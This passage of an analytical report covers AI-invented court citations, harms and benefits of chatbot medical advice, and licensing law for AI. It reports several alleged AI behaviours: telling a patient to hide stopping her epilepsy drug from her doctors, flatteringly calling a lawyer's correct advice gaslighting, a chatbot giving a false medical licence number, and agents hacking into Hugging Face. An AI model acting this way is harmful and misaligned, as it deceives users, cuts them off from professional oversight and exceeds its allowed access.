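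This estimate is crude because it applies the federal share of cases and one county's AI use to a national list. It also cannot separate the effect of the signature from the effects of legal training and paid access to a legal database, where checking whether a case exists takes less than a minute. The list includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Judges may check a self-represented person's citations more readily than a lawyer's, which would exaggerate the gap.

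American entries for lawyers on the list rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, examined 114 American cases and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where there may be no colleague to check their work. Specialised products don't remove the risk, since about 30 to 40 of the 117 lawyers' entries that name a tool name one sold to the legal profession.

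In *Al-Haroun*, an English case that the High Court decided together with *Ayinde* in June 2025, the client had researched the law himself with AI tools and other online sources. His solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, rather than the other way around.

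Charlotin's numbers probably understate the defects in AI-assisted filings, since misleading accounts of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases. Dan Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Focal News that he also worries about AI-made arguments that contain nothing invented but still shouldn't be relied on.

### The court as a gate

Unlike a permit office, a court mostly checks work after accepting it. Clerks record a filing without judging its legal merit, and the opponent normally has to answer it before the judge rules. The judge's review stops a bad argument from deciding the case, but other people still have to spend time on it.

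When people ask to file without paying the fee, federal law requires judges to dismiss the case if it is frivolous or states no valid claim. Judges often do this before the defendant has to respond. Only 27.3 per cent of Cohen-Sasson's flagged plaintiffs had a fee waiver, so this early check would not have applied to most of them.

A fake case can enter legal databases through a judge's own ruling. In 2023 the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known American case of this kind, attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the invented decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, and both now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented citations.

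Some courts have tried to make people check their filings before submitting them. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is sensible because the rule covers the accuracy of the result and applies whatever tool the filer used. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had earlier considered requiring lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text. The court decided not to adopt that rule, which is reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

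Elsewhere, the rules vary by courthouse. Denning found in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that only one trial court district in North Carolina had an administrative order on AI. Rule 11 already requires everyone who signs a filing to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, so a new certificate adds little legal force. It might still remind first-time litigants to look up the cases, if they have somewhere to do it.

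Courts could also check citations automatically. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) discusses this option after identifying more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. But the best AI model in the paper's tests raised more false alarms than correct warnings, so court staff would have to confirm each result.

### Penalties for lawyers and for lay people

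Whether or not a litigant has a lawyer, judges can reject or strike a bad filing, dismiss the case, and order whoever signed the filing to pay a fine or the opponent's costs. A lawyer can also lose the right to practise. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The English court said its powers run from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, and it referred her and the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* to their regulators.

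American courts have used similar powers. Vaquill lists a Colorado lawyer who was suspended for a year and a day, most of it on probation, after falsely blaming an intern. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from appearing before it for six months. The largest payment, about $110,000, was in an Oregon case where the judge found that the lawyers had tried to cover up the problem. Several courts wrote that an honest admission would have led to a lighter penalty.

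People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and they seem to be fined less often than lawyers. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reported that at least 24 had been fined by March 2026, and that the largest order was for more than $66,000 in fees. Around that time, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the number of American cases in Charlotin's database at about 800. If 60 per cent of those cases involved self-represented people, roughly one in 20 of those people had to pay. Among lawyers, the October data show a payment in 158 of 587 cases, or about one in four, with a median of $3,000.

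Fines also run into Shavell's problem, since a person who cannot afford a lawyer may be unable to pay a fine. Losing the case may be a more serious threat. When a judge throws out a self-represented person's claim over false citations, the person who filed them bears the loss, whereas a lawyer's client bears the loss for the lawyer's mistake.

Courts, including those in England, can order people who repeatedly file baseless cases to get permission before filing another. Such orders are a suitable response to someone who uses AI to produce dozens of lawsuits, but 79 per cent of Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before.

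The number of errors by lawyers has risen despite the threat of discipline. AI use has also risen, so penalties may still have reduced the number of errors per AI-assisted filing.

### Who pays and who gains

Opponents and courts bear much of the burden. Strom describes large law firms facing a growing number of plaintiffs who use ChatGPT, and cites one firm's finding that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49 per cent in 2025. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over the costs of one such dispute. Federal courts cannot hire more judges to keep up, because Congress sets the number.

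According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though they may add to the workload. Before AI, a judge often had to work out what a self-represented person was claiming, and a clear complaint saves that effort even if the claim fails. Ho thinks AI could improve the complaints of people who would otherwise have hardly any access to legal knowledge.

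It is less clear that the help reaches the poorest litigants. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, which Cohen-Sasson takes as a sign that plaintiffs with waivers are not driving the surge. But the total number of self-represented cases grew by more than half, so those shares imply that fee-waiver cases rose from an average of about 1,760 a quarter to about 2,310. More poor people are now suing without a lawyer, and the records do not show how many had a good claim that they would once have had to drop.

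## Medicine: case reports and lawsuits over AI advice followed without a doctor

A person who follows a chatbot's medical advice at home may never deal with anyone qualified to question it, whereas a false citation in a court filing goes before an opponent and a judge. We know about such people mainly from doctors who write up single patients in journals and from families who sue. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people could be helped or harmed.

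### How many people ask AI about their health

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* gives a similar figure of 34 per cent for June 2026. A quarter of adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 per cent had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor.

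Company figures are much larger because they cover the whole world. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that American users sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's care in October 2026. These totals include trivial questions as well as dangerous ones, so they show demand but are a poor measure of risk.

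KFF found that 58 per cent of people who asked an AI system about a physical health problem later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 per cent of those who asked about mental health. About 12 per cent of all adults, and 21 per cent of those aged 18 to 29, asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up. Many of them probably did not need a doctor, since people who look up a cold do not usually book an appointment.

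West Health and Gallup asked people whether AI advice had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14 per cent of recent users said yes, and project this to 14 million adults. That projection implies about 100 million recent users, but the same article says that 25 per cent of adults, or about 67 million people, have used AI for health. With that smaller base, about 9 million people would have skipped a visit. Either figure is large for a single month, but the survey did not cover whether the skipped visits mattered.

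Cost is one reason people use AI for health advice. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 per cent of recent users told Gallup they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 per cent in households earning $180,000 or more. But Pew Research Center found that 48 per cent of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income adults. The typical user can therefore afford a doctor, but a poorer minority might get no advice at all without a chatbot.

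### Four patients in medical journals

In the best-known case, a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood appeared to contain far too much chloride, because bromide registers as chloride on the usual laboratory test. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

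*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who developed bromide poisoning from a diet he had designed himself. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his food. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide he had bought online. Many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide in the early twentieth century, but American regulators eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989. The man recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks later without antipsychotic medication.

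ChatGPT's role is uncertain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They think what he read about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. A clinician would presumably have asked. But the man also distilled his own water and lived on an extremely restricted diet that had left him short of several vitamins, so he might have tried something dangerous without AI. OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

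*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss man in his sixties who had episodes of double vision a few days after a heart procedure. The specialist who had treated him contributed to the delay by wrongly calling the symptoms harmless, but told him to see a doctor or go to hospital if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT instead, hoping for an answer that would spare him the trip. It replied that such disturbances were possible after the procedure and usually temporary, so he stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. He was diagnosed with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often comes before a stroke, and went home two days later with no lasting damage.

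The title of that report blames ChatGPT, which seems too strong, because the chatbot had also told him to inform his doctor and the specialist had already reassured him. The wording of his question also mattered. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. When the doctors instead asked whether it could be a stroke, ChatGPT urged them to seek care immediately. He had already suspected a stroke but didn't mention it, much as users in the Oxford-led trial left out details the models needed.

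Two reports from 2026 describe benefits from following AI advice. In one, a man in Japan in his early sixties had chest discomfort, pain in his lower teeth and a cold sweat, which he blamed on a dental problem or tiredness. His blood pressure looked normal to him, and the nearby heart clinics were closed. He typed his symptoms into an AI system, which told him to contact the emergency services at once. He asked twice more and got the same answer, then had his family call an ambulance 11 minutes after the symptoms began. An artery supplying his heart was 99 per cent blocked, and surgeons opened it within 115 minutes of the first symptom. Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi (2026), in *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, credit the bluntness of the instruction for his quick call. He might have called anyway as the pain went on, but even half an hour's delay can lead to the loss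 of heart muscle.

The other report, *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (2026), describes both a benefit and a harm. Pauz, Kremer and colleagues treated a 34-year-old man in Hamburg who had suffered attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since early childhood. Almost three decades of scans and other examinations had not explained them. In June 2025 he described his history to the Chinese model DeepSeek in a long conversation. Once he mentioned that each attack ended after about four days, it put familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease, at the top of its list of possible diagnoses.

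He arranged a genetic test in Egypt, where he was born, and it found two disease-causing variants. He then got colchicine, the standard drug, from an Egyptian pharmacy and took it without seeing a specialist. The attacks stopped completely, but a liver enzyme rose to several times the normal level, and he had to pause the drug and restart at half the dose under a doctor's supervision. Specialists later confirmed the diagnosis. DeepSeek had repeatedly advised him to see a specialist before starting treatment, but it had also given him specific doses. Pauz and colleagues suspect that such warnings do little when they come with confident, usable instructions.

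His doctors had failed him for most of his life, and the AI system helped him find the right answer. A specialist's approval would still have helped with the part that went wrong, because he was also taking a drug for multiple sclerosis and needed blood tests from the start.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. He claims that the advice often came with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI says the chatbot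 is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

A lawsuit sought to block a feature that lets American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the feature the day after the suit was filed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

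The second suit concerns a dosing schedule. Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in late October. They allege that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT designed the schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

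Neurologists sometimes take patients off epilepsy drugs. They first consider how likely the seizures are to return, then lower the dose slowly and tell the patient what to avoid in the meantime, such as driving. If the parents are right, Wan had doctors who could have done all this, and the chatbot steered her away from them.

Causation will be hard to settle. Stopping a seizure drug raises the risk of a fatal seizure, but some people with epilepsy die suddenly while taking their medication. The court would also have to consider whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT's help. But the lawsuits have an advantage over the bromide report because a court can order both sides to produce the conversations.

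Eight state attorneys general made similar complaints in suits filed on 14 October, which list dangerous medical advice among the harms (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. That avoids the harder question of whether a chatbot can practise medicine, which Pennsylvania's action against a chatbot company raises directly.

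### Which gates remain

The prescription is still the strongest gate in medicine, but it applied to few of the decisions in these cases.

| What the person does | Whose approval American rules require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a prescription drug from a local pharmacy | A licensed prescriber, then a pharmacist | Stimulants such as Adderall |
| Stops or reduces a prescribed drug | Nobody's | Bowen Wan, as her parents allege |
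| Stays at home with symptoms | Nobody's | Scott Winters, as he alleges |
| Takes a dietary supplement | Nobody's, and regulators do not approve supplements before sale | High-dose vitamins |
| Swallows a chemical sold for another purpose | Nobody's | The man who ate sodium bromide |

Buying drugs abroad weakens even the check in the first row, as the colchicine case suggests. Websites also weaken it by selling injectable drugs labelled "for research use only" to people who plainly intend to inject themselves. An AI system can supply what these sellers leave out, including the dose, the schedule and reassurance.

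People also use AI advice to treat relatives. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes how one of its writers did this when his elderly father developed a severe itchy rash and the first dermatology appointment was months away. He gave several chatbots his father's clinical notes, blood results and photographs, and they pointed to a possible link with chronic kidney disease. He then drew up a plan of diet changes, moisturisers and steroid creams. Pharmacies sell weak steroid creams without a prescription, so a family can follow a plan like this with no professional involved. The diet is the riskier part, because eating too little or too much can harm a person with kidney disease.

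A rule that made adults ask permission to stop a drug would be oppressive and impossible to enforce. But a pharmacy could notice when someone stops collecting an epilepsy drug and phone to ask why, which would restore some of the professional check without taking the decision away from the patient.

### Prescriptions for sale

Even where a drug requires a prescription, a patient can look for a prescriber who asks few questions. Done Global, an American telehealth company, sold monthly subscriptions that gave people access to clinicians who could prescribe Adderall and other stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Federal prosecutors charged its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, in June 2024, and in November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted both of conspiring to distribute controlled substances illegally and to commit healthcare fraud.

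According to the US Justice Department, Done arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in more than $100 million. Prosecutors said that, to keep review short, the company limited first appointments to under 30 minutes, restricted the information prescribers could see, and told them to prescribe even to people who did not qualify. They said it also paid prescribers nothing for follow-up care and used an automatic refill feature.

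AI was not part of the charges, but the case is relevant because the clinicians had real licences and each prescription had a real signature. In the formula for released defects, c was 1 because a clinician approved every prescription, but r was low because the business gave that clinician little time, information or reason to refuse. The case resembles that of an engineer who sells the use of a genuine seal. Someone who arrived with a chatbot's diagnosis and knew which symptoms to mention would easily get a prescription from a company like this.

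The pharmacy chain CVS decided in 2022 to stop filling Done's prescriptions for controlled drugs, so the pharmacist's separate check had some value where the prescriber's had failed. The signed prescriptions also gave prosecutors a record to follow. But after the arrests, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 patients could lose access to their medication, and that some might turn to illegal pills, which can contain fentanyl. Many of those patients presumably did have ADHD.

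Utah's pilot of AI prescribing raises the opposite possibility, that software could review a routine renewal more carefully than a hurried clinician does.

### How often advice leads to harm

A case report can show one way that harm happens. The bromide case, for example, shows that a person might act on such an answer. Neither case reports nor lawsuits can show how often this happens.

If 9 million Americans a month skip a doctor's visit because of AI advice, the lower of the two figures from Gallup's survey, then 90 of them a month would be seriously harmed at a rate of one in 100,000, and 9,000 at a rate of one in 1,000. A few published cases and a series of lawsuits would be consistent with either rate, because most harmed patients would never mention a chatbot and most doctors would never ask.

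The cases that surface are a biased sample. Hospital doctors see the people whose plans went wrong, and journals prefer unusual cases. A person whom a chatbot correctly told to rest at home leaves no record, and neither does someone who died at home after a reassuring answer, unless a relative finds the conversation.

Research reviews have found little evidence of how often people follow AI health advice or are harmed by it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review from September 2026, found that studies of whether people follow chatbot advice relied largely on what participants said they would do. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 gave 94 answers to incomplete, realistic questions, and evaluators judged only 31 per cent of them correct. The experiment did not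 measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

The closest thing to incidence data is users' own reports. Raynes and Maese found that 11 per cent of recent users had received AI advice they believed was unsafe, while 22 per cent said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier and 19 per cent said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. These figures do not show that AI helps twice as many people as it endangers. The 11 per cent excludes people who did not recognise unsafe advice, who are the most likely to have followed it. Those who said AI helped them identify a problem earlier might have got the same answer from a search engine, and some may have been wrong about the benefit.

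Emergency departments and poison centres could provide better numbers. They already record why people come in or call, and could also ask whether an AI system had advised them. OpenAI is in an even better position because some users have connected their medical records. With their consent, it could compare what ChatGPT told them about a symptom with what a doctor later found. That would still miss people who never saw a doctor, so researchers would also need to follow up a random sample of users who had asked about serious symptoms.

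## Legal tests: applying licensing law to AI systems and their makers

Several people suing OpenAI over medical advice also accuse it of practising medicine without a licence, as in the epilepsy case Law360 reported and the case described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Legislatures wrote licensing laws for people who sell their own skill, so a court must first decide whether a company that supplies a chatbot is practising a profession. An insurer's lawsuit over legal work, filed in Chicago in March 2026, raises that question directly.

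### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. According to the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), the company approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disability. She sued, represented by lawyers, and settled in January 2024, giving up all claims over the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

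A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement had left out important facts and that she wanted to reopen the case. He replied that it had not and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed that he was, and that she then dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot instead.

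On 22 January 2025 she filed a motion to reopen the case, arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge refused three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, counts more than 60 filings and a subpoena. The complaint lists more, with 30 further documents in the closed case and 57 in the new one, all allegedly drafted by ChatGPT or with its help. One is a demand for medical proof, made after Nippon's lawyer asked for extra time because of an injury. Another cites a nonexistent federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same citation and a summary. The model may have garbled a real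 case, since in 2011 the Illinois Supreme Court decided a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause.

Nippon wants OpenAI to pay its costs, which it puts at about $300,000, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It accuses OpenAI of unauthorised practice, aiding an abuse of the court's process, and interfering with a contract, which means deliberately inducing someone to break it.

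These are one side's allegations, and one of Nippon's two lawyers on the complaint is the man whose medical proof Dela Torre demanded. The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is fairly good. They share its layout and icons, and Dela Torre described it in court as a tool for people without lawyers. The claim that it induced her to break the settlement is weaker, because she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before she showed ChatGPT his reply. Still, her lawyer had already given her correct advice, and if Nippon is right, ChatGPT's main contribution was to persuade her to ignore it.

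### Whether a tool can practise law

Nippon sued under the Illinois Attorney Act (*705 ILCS 205/1*), which forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. An offender is guilty of contempt of court and may have to pay actual damages and a civil penalty of up to $5,000.

Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois statute, *705 ILCS 220/1*, fits better, and that Nippon did not plead it. The statute makes it unlawful for a corporation to furnish legal services or advice, though *705 ILCS 220/5* exempts corporations not organised for profit. That exemption would probably protect the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, but not OpenAI Group, the company that runs ChatGPT.

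Because the lawsuit relied on the older statute, OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. It made this argument in its May 2026 request to dismiss the case, which RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes. The company called ChatGPT a helpful tool that Dela Torre was entitled to use in representing herself, and said the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require.

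Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It says OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also submitted OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. The report makes it harder for OpenAI to describe its models as mere text predictors, but a model's pursuit of a goal in a test is poor evidence that the company meant to break Dela Torre's settlement.

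Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in treating its product as good enough to write briefs but too simple to give advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since publishing a law book also helps people without being the practice of law. In 1967 New York's highest court held that Norman Dacey had not practised law by publishing a popular guide to avoiding probate, with blank forms, because he had not advised any particular reader. ChatGPT, by contrast, read Dela Torre's letter and wrote for her case. That is closer to what an unlicensed friend might do, and Kalish believes a court would easily find against the friend.

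Earlier cases did not settle how licensing law applies to software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, was unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature quickly exempted software with a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. In 2015 another federal appeals court, in a dispute over a contract lawyer's overtime, reasoned that a person doing work that a machine could do entirely is not practising law. If courts applied that reasoning to current AI, very little legal work would require a licence.

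According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the unauthorised practice claim focuses on the wrong issue, because unauthorised practice statutes regulate humans who present themselves as lawyers. For the other two claims, the plaintiff need only show that OpenAI's system predictably produced baseless filings that harmed somebody else. *Designed to Cross* favours treating the case as one about a defective product.

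The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A ruling that OpenAI practised law would put almost any tailored legal answer at risk in Illinois, even if the answer was correct. A ruling that software cannot practise law would leave it to the state's legislature to decide whether to pass a law on AI, as several states have done for medicine and therapy.

### Posing as a professional, or doing the work of one

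Laws on AI professional advice either bar a chatbot from claiming a credential or bar it from providing the service.

Pennsylvania's case is mainly about a chatbot's false claim to be licensed. In May 2026 the state's Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users create and talk to fictional characters. The character at issue, "Emilie", offered psychiatric assessments and had more than 45,000 interactions with users by mid-April, according to the law firm Dechert. When asked, Emilie said she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. The character also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and authority to prescribe, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

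Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration said that nobody may hold themselves out as a licensed medical professional without the proper credentials. The state is seeking an injunction but no money. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state's Medical Practice Act does not require it to prove that anyone was injured. This makes the case much simpler than the suits over medical advice, in which families must show that a particular answer caused a particular harm.

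The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries disclaimers (Cooley, 2026). The disclaimers help, but a user who then asks directly and receives a licence number has some reason to doubt them. The problem goes beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a month after the suit, the news outlet Spotlight PA got false Pennsylvania licence numbers from bots on five other websites. The reporter chose or created doctor characters and asked them for diagnoses, so the test shows that these services permit such claims but not how often ordinary users see them.

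California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI companies to use titles, wording or design features that imply a licensed human is providing health care. It gives the health licensing boards power to enforce the rule, but still allows AI to answer medical questions.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt, so it is unclear how the law treats a general chatbot that comforts an unhappy user without calling it therapy.

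Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026 (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Nevada's law combines both approaches.

New York's proposal reaches furthest because it covers many professions. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes it as a bill that would let users sue over chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and Forrest and Caravello's *Containment and Counsel* lists the amended version, S. 7263A, as an "AI Impersonation Bill". The bill as introduced was broader than those descriptions. It would have barred a chatbot from giving any substantive advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, even if the chatbot never claimed a licence, and telling users they were talking to a machine would not have protected the company. MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026) notes that the legislature had advanced the bill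 by May 2026.

| Law or case | What it targets | Impersonation or the service itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies | A chatbot that claimed a medical licence | Mainly impersonation |
| California, Assembly Bill 489 | Wording or design that implies a licensed human | Impersonation |
| Nevada, 2025 law | Claims that AI can provide mental health care, and systems built to provide it | Both |
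| Illinois, 2025 therapy law | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | The service |
| Illinois Attorney Act, as Nippon reads it | Tailored legal help | The service |
| New York, S. 7263 as introduced | Advice that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give | Both |

A false licence number does the same damage as a forged engineer's seal, because both make people trust a check that nobody carried out. Bans on impersonation prevent this, and they are easy to enforce, since an official can ask the chatbot whether it is licensed. However, nothing in the published accounts of the man who ate sodium bromide, or of the Swiss man who waited a day with stroke symptoms, suggests that ChatGPT pretended to be a doctor. A ban on medical advice would have covered both cases, but it would also have stopped an AI system from telling a man in Japan to call an ambulance during his heart attack.

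### When advice is protected speech

The First Amendment limits how far American states can go in regulating professional advice. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. States may still regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally, for example by requiring surgeons to explain an operation before performing it. Laws on advice are harder to classify because advice is almost entirely speech.

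The Court returned to the problem in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that barred therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that when the treatment consists only of talk, the law restricts speech based on viewpoint, because it allows counsellors to support one outcome but not the other. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. The strictest such test, strict scrutiny, requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

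*Chiles* does not abolish licensing for professions practiced through speech. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech on a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Illinois's therapy law fits this description because it applies regardless of what the AI recommends. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought states should be able to regulate medical treatment even when a professional delivers it in words.

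*Upsolve v. James* is closer to the position of AI companies because it concerns unlicensed advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to help New Yorkers use a one-page form to answer debt collection lawsuits. In 2022 a district judge blocked the state from enforcing its unauthorised practice rules against the programme. A federal appeals court lifted that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restricted Upsolve's speech, but found that they did so regardless of its content. It told the district judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rules serve an important interest and do not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

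Evidence matters under intermediate scrutiny. New York would have to say why it must stop trained volunteers from explaining a one-page form when many defendants would otherwise get no advice. A state that banned AI legal advice would similarly have to justify the ban, and could point to invented citations and the cost to opponents. The company challenging the ban could point to Judge Braswell's view that AI-assisted filings are easier to rule on. A narrower rule, such as one requiring AI systems to check their citations, would be easier to defend than a total ban.

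Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that it did. Even if the software has no rights, OpenAI could invoke its users' right to receive information, which American courts have long recognised.

States have a much stronger case against impersonation. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising, so a company cannot claim a right to sell advice under a false licence. Character Technologies argues that its characters are fiction, which is the best available defence because novels and plays often feature invented doctors.

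Oregon's engineering licensing board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights using his own calculations and called himself an engineer. A federal judge ruled in his favour in 2018. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court upheld North Carolina's requirement that a drone operator have a surveying licence to sell aerial maps, because it treated the law as regulating conduct rather than speech. A state could therefore probably require a licence for AI-made plans that go to a permit office, but would struggle to stop a chatbot from discussing whether a beam looks too small.

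### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

Utah has taken the opposite approach by allowing an AI system to do licensed work under supervision. Its 2024 AI law created a state office that can relax particular rules for companies that agree to conditions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, in most cases without a doctor approving each renewal.

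In a Utah pilot, patients can ask an AI system to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The system checks the prescription history, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. At launch it covered about 190 common drugs and cost $4 a renewal. The pilot excludes painkillers that people might abuse, ADHD drugs and injections, so it could not repeat what Done Global did with Adderall.

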